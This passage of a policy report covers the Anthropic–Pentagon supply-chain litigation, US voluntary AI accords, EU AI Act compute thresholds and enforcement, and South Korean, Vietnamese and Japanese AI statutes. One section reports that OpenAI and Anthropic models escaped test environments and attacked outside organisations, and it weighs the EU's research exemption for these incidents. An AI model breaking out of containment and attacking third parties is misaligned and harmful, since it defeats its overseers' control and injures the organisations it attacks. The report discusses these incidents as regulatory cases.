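The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other statute in September, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives its reasons. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

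Section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. The agency head must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as the Pentagon needed.

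According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied at the hearing in May that the Pentagon had an obvious, less intrusive option, which was to stop buying Claude if it did not suit the department's needs. The lawyer added that officials usually reserve such labels for companies from hostile countries. The argument is strong, but ending the Pentagon's own purchases would not fully address its concern that contractors could build Claude into systems it relies on.

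The meaning of "manipulate" is harder to settle. The word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it could well refer only to hostile acts, which would exclude a company that openly announces what its product will not do. The majority did not require a hostile motive. If that reading stands, an agency could use the same power against any software supplier whose safety restrictions get in the way of a task. *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret the word themselves, so the Pentagon's own reading should carry no special weight.

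The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had argued for more regulation of AI. It also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaint. An agency must normally warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but the statute lets the agency delay these steps when national security is urgent. The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

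Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, but a split panel and a conflicting decision in California also make a rehearing more likely.

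Until then the section 4713 exclusion stands, so Anthropic's victory in California gives it limited relief. The order imposes no fine, and the company can keep its restrictions if it accepts the loss of Pentagon business. But the order gives other developers a financial reason to accept a military customer's terms. It is a binding federal act aimed at a frontier developer, but it discourages restrictions on a model's use.

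### Voluntary reviews and the White House Accord

The Trump administration has dealt with the safety of frontier models through voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, after postponing an earlier version in May because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order asks developers to submit certain advanced models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that developers can decline.

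Trump and the heads of the AI industry announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without describing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". At the time, the Pentagon was still excluding his company as a security risk.

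The document had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

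The companies have promised more than Biden's order required, because the accord calls for an outside auditor, while the order made developers report the results of their own tests. Officials also moved faster on the accord, taking about nine weeks from the signing to produce a list of dates, whereas the Commerce Department needed more than ten months to propose its reporting rule. But a company that misses the 31 December deadline breaks no law, and the government cannot punish it under the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among the six signatories, so they don't have even a moral obligation to follow it.

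An older statute could give the promises some legal force by letting the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, sue companies that deceive the public. A developer that advertised an outside safety audit but never commissioned one would risk such a case. In Italy, DeepSeek's offers to the competition authority similarly became binding commitments. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which would be easier for a false statement about a product than for a promised board committee meeting that never took place.

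## European Union: what the AI Act leaves to the Commission

Unlike the United States, the EU has a general statute on AI. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in 2024, though country-by-country counts of AI laws can miss it. The Act sets out in broad terms the duties that developers of very large models have to the public. The details are in texts from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which is also the only body that can enforce these duties.

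### The Commission's instruments

The Act lets the Commission make two kinds of binding rule. Delegated acts can amend or supplement less essential parts of the statute, such as the compute threshold for extra duties on AI models. Implementing acts can set uniform conditions for applying the statute, such as the procedure for imposing a fine. Some implementing acts are called "regulations", like the AI Act, although Parliament does not vote on them.

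The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, and it assesses codes of practice that outside experts draft with the industry, but neither the guidelines nor the codes are binding on companies.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Binding on companies | What Parliament and the Council can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting national experts | Yes | Either can veto it |
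| Implementing act | The Commission, subject to a vote by a committee of national officials | Yes | Tell the Commission that it is exceeding its powers |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No | Nothing formal |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with developers and others | No | Nothing formal |

Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but not edit it. *Chapter XI* of the AI Act, in an online edition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to send each delegated act to both institutions at the same time. The delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

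Implementing acts give national governments more influence and Parliament less. If a large enough majority of the committee votes against a draft, the Commission normally cannot adopt it. If Parliament complains that a draft goes beyond the Commission's powers, the Commission must review it but can still keep it.

The Commission also has a lot of control over its own timetable. Lexis+ (2026), a legal news service, reported that the Commission had ranked its work on the Act for the year, with the procedure for fines at the top and several items "de-prioritised".

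### From training plan to notification

Suppose an American company plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sell access to it in Europe.

The company first has to decide whether its model is a "general-purpose AI model", the category that the duties cover. The AI Act defines this as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model will usually qualify if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The company's model took 300 times that many operations to train. A model that took just as much computing power but can only play chess or forecast the weather would not qualify.

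The Act itself sets the next threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. That makes it a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", one that could cause widespread harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, and its developer has extra duties. The company's model is at three times the threshold. In its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission cited an estimate that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

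The AI Act sets the training-compute threshold above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, but Article 51 requires the Commission to raise or lower it by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk, and Parliament would not have to vote for the change.

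The statute also contains the duty to notify. *Article 52* gives the company two weeks from when its model meets the condition, or from when the company knows that it will. The guidelines determine when that period begins. They tell companies to estimate their total compute before the main training run and, if the estimate is over the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks.

With 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, the company would pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days and finish training after about 87. On the Commission's reading, the company would have to notify at about the time training began, up to three months before the model was finished. In the notification, the company must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the number. If it does not notify, the Commission can classify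 the model itself and impose a fine.

### Contesting the classification

Article 52 of the AI Act lets a company argue, when it notifies the Commission of a model, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Most of the rules for making this argument are in the Commission's guidelines, which put the burden of proof on the company.

The company's best argument would probably be that its model is not among the most advanced. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models, and the guidelines state that this standard will rise over time. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might have been close to the leading models in 2024 and well behind them by the end of 2026. The company could support its case with benchmark scores, or with forecast scores if training had not finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above the threshold,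 so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 would have a stronger case.

The company cannot avoid the extra duties by pointing to its safety measures, because under the guidelines a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce them. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. Before rejecting those arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

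A company that convinces the Commission its model is not a systemic risk would still have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially. The Commission can also designate any general-purpose model as a systemic risk, even one below the compute threshold, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the number of users and the model's autonomy. The company would then have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and would need new reasons.

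### The duties and the Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act set out the main duties briefly. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Lighter rules apply to some open models, but not to those with systemic risk. The company in the example must also evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specify which dangers to test for or how many days count as undue delay.

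The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in these details. Its safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. China's filing standard has no test for the first two. Signatories must submit a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, with longer deadlines for some other harms.

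The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must use other adequate means to show that it complies. The Act itself provides for this choice, but the detailed safety measures are in the Code.

### Who else becomes a provider

A German firm might adapt an American company's model and sell its own version. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, but it does not specify how much the firm must change the model to count as its developer.

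Under its guidelines, the Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper. For this model, a third is 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so the German firm would almost certainly not become a provider. If it did exceed the threshold, it would also take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

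The one-third rule is generous to European start-ups that build on American or Chinese models. But compute can be a poor measure of how much a modification matters, because removing a model's safety training can take very little computing power. The Commission says it will assess each case individually, so a dangerous modification below the threshold could still count. A firm could not tell that in advance from the threshold alone.

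### A voluntary code with consequences

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Critics also complain that a document no legislature approved has become binding in practice. The guidelines give them some support, because even a company that rejects the Code may have to measure itself against it. The Commission will focus on whether companies that sign the Code keep to it. Companies that do not sign should explain how they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

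The Commission's defenders reply that a company may prove compliance another way, and that nobody can fine it just for refusing to sign the Code. The guidelines state that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July law amending the Act, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. The Commission could still find that a company had broken the Act despite following the Code.

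The Code's defenders are right about the law, and its critics are mostly right about the cost of not signing. Meta can afford to build a separate compliance case for each of its models, but a smaller developer would probably find it cheaper to sign. Still, developers would likely not have faced lighter rules without the Code. If it had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules by implementing act under Article 56(9) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), and those rules would have bound everyone, including Meta.

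### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, the Commission could also strengthen the Code by approving it through an implementing act. Under the original Article 56 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), this would have given the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not specify what that meant for companies that had not signed, and some could reasonably fear that a voluntary code would become binding on everyone.

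The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, and it kept its power under Article 56(9) to write common rules where a code falls short. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's power to fine model providers began.

The best-known change delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

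The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a frontier developer's chatbot. Exceptions include law enforcement and regulated products. For the systems this authority covers, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

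The Omnibus barely changed the rules for the models themselves. It kept the 10^25 threshold, the notification duty, the right to contest a classification, the safety duties and the maximum fine. It also kept the exemption for research, which became the main legal issue in the Commission's first big case.

### Fines and the procedure for imposing them

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement.

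*Article 101*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

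The Act left the enforcement procedure to an implementing act. The Commission published a draft and took comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). After the committee of national officials gave its opinion, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power to fine did.

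The regulation lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level that the company's own employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

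Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which cannot exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

The final text adds no substantive duties, consistent with PPC Land's description of the draft as procedural, but it does contain a considerable power. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a likely breach and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but its articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim orders of this kind. A company that received one would probably argue in court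 that the Commission had used a procedural rule to give itself a new power.

### The escaped agents and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

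On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some October headlines had already described an investigation. Both accounts can be accurate, because the procedural regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

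The companies' best defence is in the AI Act itself, because both breaches happened during tests. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It also cites Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act altogether.

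People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support that view, since they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and count later versions that the same company develops from that run as the same model. A company must assess systemic risks throughout that life. On this reading, if an escaped version came from the same training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the company could not easily call it a research model.

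The Commission can also point to Article 52, which requires a company to notify as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, possibly before it has sold anything. Parliament and the Council evidently meant at least one duty to apply during development. But a duty to notify does not necessarily imply a duty to assess every internal test, and the exemption explicitly mentions testing.

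The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory. The phrase does not fit well when an agent gets out of a test by accident.

The case may therefore depend on whether each model shared a training run with a product already on the European market. The Commission's position looks fairly strong for models that did. Otherwise, the companies have the better reading of the statute, which the guidelines cannot override.

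Timing could give the companies a second defence. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The duty to assess risks already applied, but a company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before 2 August. The Commission would have a better case if it found that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date.

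If the Court of Justice sided with the companies on the exemption, the EU would have a gap similar to the one in China's filing rules. A developer would have to tell the Commission that it was training a very large model, but the Act's safety duties would not cover what that model did in tests before its release.

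## South Korea, Vietnam and Japan: AI statutes with and without decrees

South Korea, Vietnam and Japan have each passed a general AI statute since December 2024, and a count of laws gives each statute the same weight. Stanford HAI's G20 chart lists 17 laws for South Korea and 10 for Japan, and omits Vietnam, which is not a G20 member. South Korea's statute contains a safety duty for the largest models, but a presidential decree defines which models qualify. Vietnam's statute took effect two months before the government issued the decree with the details. Under Japan's statute, companies should cooperate with the government but face no penalty if they refuse.

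### South Korea's Act and its decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI statute, commonly called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) is an English translation of the text. The president signed the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, so companies got the final details one day before they had to comply, though they had already seen drafts. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT missed its own deadline of June 2025, released a first draft in September and opened a 40-day comment period in November.

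Lawmakers often say that 80% to 90% of the Act promotes industry. The table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) gives this claim some support. Of the 46 articles in the amended Act, 17 are in the chapter on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and only six, Articles 31 to 36, deal mainly with what companies must do.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary, sets those six articles beside the decree.

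| Subject | What the Act requires | What the decree adds |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, set up a risk-management system and send the results to the ministry | The compute threshold and two further conditions |
| High-impact AI | Check before launch whether a product is high-impact and, if it is, manage its risks | Factors for deciding, and details of the safety measures |
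| Generative AI | Tell users in advance and label the output | Accepted kinds of notice and label, and exceptions |
| Foreign companies | Appoint a representative in Korea | The size at which this duty begins |

Ministerial notices rank below the decree and cover what a company must document and when it must file. Guidelines with checklists and examples rank below the notices. Baker Botts, an American law firm that studied the drafts, describes the guidelines as non-binding but meant to shape how companies comply. Eichen writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act itself gives little detail on which company in a supply chain owes which duty, so in practice companies need to read the guidelines closely.

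### Which models the safety duty covers

The Act left the president to set the compute threshold for the Article 32 safety duty by decree, so without a decree the duty would have covered no models.

The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Officials looked at American practice when they chose it, and it matches the number in President Biden's revoked executive order. The threshold is a total for the whole training run, although some English descriptions, including Lee's, give it as operations per second.

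Besides meeting the compute criterion, the model must use state-of-the-art technology and be likely to have a broad and significant effect on fundamental rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide for American exporters, lists the same criteria.

These extra conditions make the Korean test much narrower than the EU's, which presumes systemic risk from compute alone. In South Korea, a developer whose model took 5 × 10^26 operations could argue that the model is unlikely to affect people's rights on a large scale. The government may have narrowed the test late in the process. Baker Botts described the drafts as covering systems above 10^26 operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", while Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree joins the conditions with "and".

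When the Act took effect, officials appear to have thought that no existing model, Korean or foreign, qualified. Outside estimates already put xAI's Grok 4 at several times 10^26 operations, so the ministry either distrusted those estimates or thought the other conditions ruled the model out. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the ministry would usually need the company's own figures to settle the question.

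*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the ministry nonetheless presented the safety duty as a world first. The safety duties in the EU's AI Act already applied, so the claim is true only if the EU does not count as a country.

A company that meets all three conditions sends its results to the ministry. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration mentions a step where the ministry approves a model, so the Korean duty looks closer to Biden's reporting order than to China's model filing.

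### High-impact AI

High-impact AI is the Korean category closest to the EU's high-risk systems. The Act lists ten areas of use:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- government decisions about public services
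- student assessment, from nursery to secondary school

The president can add areas by decree, though Shin & Kim do not mention any additions.

A company has to look at where it uses AI, whatever its industry. A lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo gives the example of a car-parts maker that uses AI to screen job applicants (정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*). Its hiring software is in a listed area even though its products are not.

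The ministry's guidelines then require a second step, which considers how severe and frequent the risks are, what would happen if the system failed, and how much a person actually intervenes. Software that corrects typing errors in a CV would probably count as low-impact, but software that ranks the applicants probably would not. The lawyer warns that a company can't avoid the high-impact category by having an employee approve the ranking if the employee simply copies it.

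The company makes this assessment itself before launch and can ask the ministry for a ruling if it is unsure. The lawyer recommends keeping a written record even when the answer is no, because otherwise the company cannot prove that it checked.

Companies are still having trouble with the rules. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about notices and labels (조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In November a lawyer from another large Seoul firm complained that it was unclear who had which duties, and that the law had too few procedures for settling responsibility when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

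### Small fines and a long grace period

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can impose it on a company that fails to tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, or that fails to appoint a required Korean representative. For missing labels or poor management of high-impact AI, the ministry first orders the company to correct the problem and can fine it for disobeying. Shin & Kim list no separate penalty for breaching the safety duty on the largest models, so the ministry would presumably have to issue an order first in that case too.

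A foreign company must appoint a representative if, among other triggers, its annual revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won. The maximum fine is 0.3% of that amount, and it is trivial for the largest American developers.

The ministry is not collecting even these fines yet. It has promised a grace period of at least one year, lasting until January 2027 or later, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human-rights violations. The Hwawoo lawyer stresses that the duties still apply during this period.

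Industry groups and civil society criticise the Act for opposite reasons. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply, and one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until 2029. Civil-society groups object that the Act requires documents and assessments but does little to make AI safe or help people it harms. Lee argues that the Act would require only a watermark on sexual images like those that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was making from ordinary photos in January 2026. This is a fair criticism of the Act, but Korean criminal law already covers the people who make these images. According to Lee, anyone who creates a sexually explicit deepfake intending to distribute it faces up to five years in prison.

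Legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the current law covers high-impact AI only in general terms and lacks a proper system for high-risk models. They underrate Article 32, though it covers so few models that it is easy to overlook. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

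The changes already in force mostly help the industry and people with poor access to AI. A second set of decree provisions, planned for 21 July 2026, covered public purchasing of AI products and added job-seekers, farmers and small-company employees outside the Seoul region to the groups that AI policy should support, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### Vietnam's law and Decree 142

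Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect 81 days later, on 1 March 2026. South Korea had allowed about a year between passage and effect. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes the Vietnamese law as heavily influenced by the EU's AI Act and notes that it leaves many provisions to further rules.

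Vietnam's AI law, which the government has published in English as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. A high-risk system could do significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security. A medium-risk system could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. Providers classify their own systems before putting them into service and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any that are medium or high risk.

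Providers had to classify their systems from 1 March, but the government had not yet issued detailed criteria, only a draft published for comment on 9 February. It issued Decree 142 on 30 April, and the decree took effect the next day. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) calls it the first detailed guidance on the law.

The decree contains the classification criteria and requires providers of medium- and high-risk systems to prepare a classification dossier, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider could have made a rough classification in March, but it could not have known whether its paperwork would satisfy the ministry. The law's central duty therefore had little practical effect for two months.

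The official list of high-risk systems was also still pending in June, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. High-risk systems have to pass a conformity assessment (a check against official requirements) before use, and an outside body has to assess some of them. Until the list appears, the provider of a borderline system can't be sure which route applies.

Systems already operating when Vietnam's AI law took effect have an extra 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on their field, and can keep running in the meantime unless they pose a serious risk (LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025)). The first deadline is therefore 1 March 2027 and the last is 1 September 2027. The law allows administrative and criminal penalties but leaves the amounts to other rules.

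Digital Policy Alert has at least two entries for Decree 142. One records the dossier as a "business registration requirement", and the other, in its *Vietnam*, records the classification criteria as an "authorisation of goods or services". For most products, the provider decides the category and notifies the ministry, so listing both entries under licensing could wrongly suggest a system like China's.

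Vietnam's three risk levels depend on the harm a system could do in use, not on training compute. A small model that screens patients could therefore rank above a frontier model that writes marketing copy.

### Japan's act without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. It requires the cabinet to adopt a national AI plan and set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister joins. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* lists the government's other tasks, including supporting research, sharing computing power and datasets, training specialists and writing guidelines in line with international standards.

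According to the Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025), the Act requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures, and under Article 16 the government investigates cases in which AI has caused harm and gives companies guidance. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* confirms that the Act has no monetary penalties. The duty to cooperate is phrased as an obligation, but it isn't a binding rule because no regulator can punish a company for ignoring it.

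The Japanese government describes the Act in much the same way. Its entry in the OECD's Policy Navigator, *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), emphasizes promotion and voluntary action over strict regulation. The national contact point added the entry on 25 June 2026, more than a year after the Diet passed the Act, so a tracker that governments fill in themselves can lag by more than a year.

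Japan's cabinet adopted the first plan under the Act in December 2025. An English text from the Cabinet Office (2026), dated 14 July, refers back to that plan as the first and presents AI as an answer to Japan's falling population, weak investment and stagnant wages, under the slogan "Japan Rebooted".

Japan's more practical instructions come from ministries. The economy and communications ministries published version 1.2 of their AI Business Guidelines on 31 March 2026, with 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes. It covers AI agents and AI that controls physical machines. Companies are free to ignore the guidelines, so the Japanese company TIMEWELL overstates their force when it calls these systems "explicit regulatory targets".

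Japan's Administrative Procedure Act bars officials from treating a company badly for declining to follow their guidance. Defenders of the Japanese approach say companies usually follow the guidance anyway, since they deal with the same ministries over contracts, subsidies and permits. That is probably right for a large Japanese firm, but an American developer that sells subscriptions over the internet has fewer such dealings and less to lose. The approach does allow quick changes. Japan's ministries have issued three versions of the guidelines in under two years, while South Korea took a year and two drafts to settle its first decree.

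The binding rules come from older statutes. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent. The commission can follow a warning with an order, and disobeying the order can bring a fine of up to ¥100 million, far above the maximum in South Korea's AI Basic Act. South Korea also has a privacy law, with fines linked to turnover, so this comparison is weak evidence of which country is stricter overall. In either country, the AI statute alone can be a poor guide to the penalties an AI company faces.

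The Diet seems to have seen a gap. When it passed the Act, both houses adopted a resolution, also non-binding, urging the government to take stronger measures against deepfakes, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### One developer in three countries

Suppose an American company has no office in South Korea, Vietnam or Japan. Its chatbot has been available in all three countries since 2025 and averages 1.5 million daily users in South Korea. In December 2026 the company releases a new closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, as a separate product.

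| | South Korea | Vietnam | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Check whether the product is high-impact | Classify the system; if medium or high risk, prepare a dossier and notify the ministry | No duty under the Act |
| Users | Advance notice and labels on output | Disclosure that they are dealing with AI, and marking of generated content | Recommendations in the guidelines |
| Safety of the model | Report to the ministry if the model meets all three conditions | Conformity assessment if the system is high-risk | Recommendations in the guidelines |
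| Local presence | Representative required | Contact point required for high-risk systems | No duty under the Act |
| Maximum fine under the AI statute | 30 million won | Left to other rules | None |
| Start of enforcement | January 2027 at the earliest, except in serious cases | Now for new systems; from March 2027 for older ones | Not applicable |

South Korea places the heaviest demands on this company. It must appoint a representative because its chatbot has more than a million daily users, and it would need one even with far fewer users if its worldwide revenue reached 1 trillion won (about $660 million). The new model is over the compute threshold and surely uses state-of-the-art technology, so the safety duty depends on the model's likely effect on fundamental rights. The cautious choice would be to send the ministry the risk assessment that the company has probably already written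 for the European Commission. The company could instead argue that a general assistant has no particular effect on rights, and would risk little if it were wrong.

In Vietnam the company would probably classify the new product as medium-risk, since people can mistake a fluent chatbot for a person or its output for human work. It would then have to prepare a dossier and notify the ministry, but officials would not test the product. The company has until at least March 2027 to bring its older chatbot into compliance. If it put the new model into that chatbot and the change raised the risk, it would probably have to classify the chatbot again and might lose the later deadline.

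In Japan the company can launch without contacting anyone. Its lawyers would still check the privacy law, and its Japanese business customers may ask whether it follows the AI Business Guidelines.

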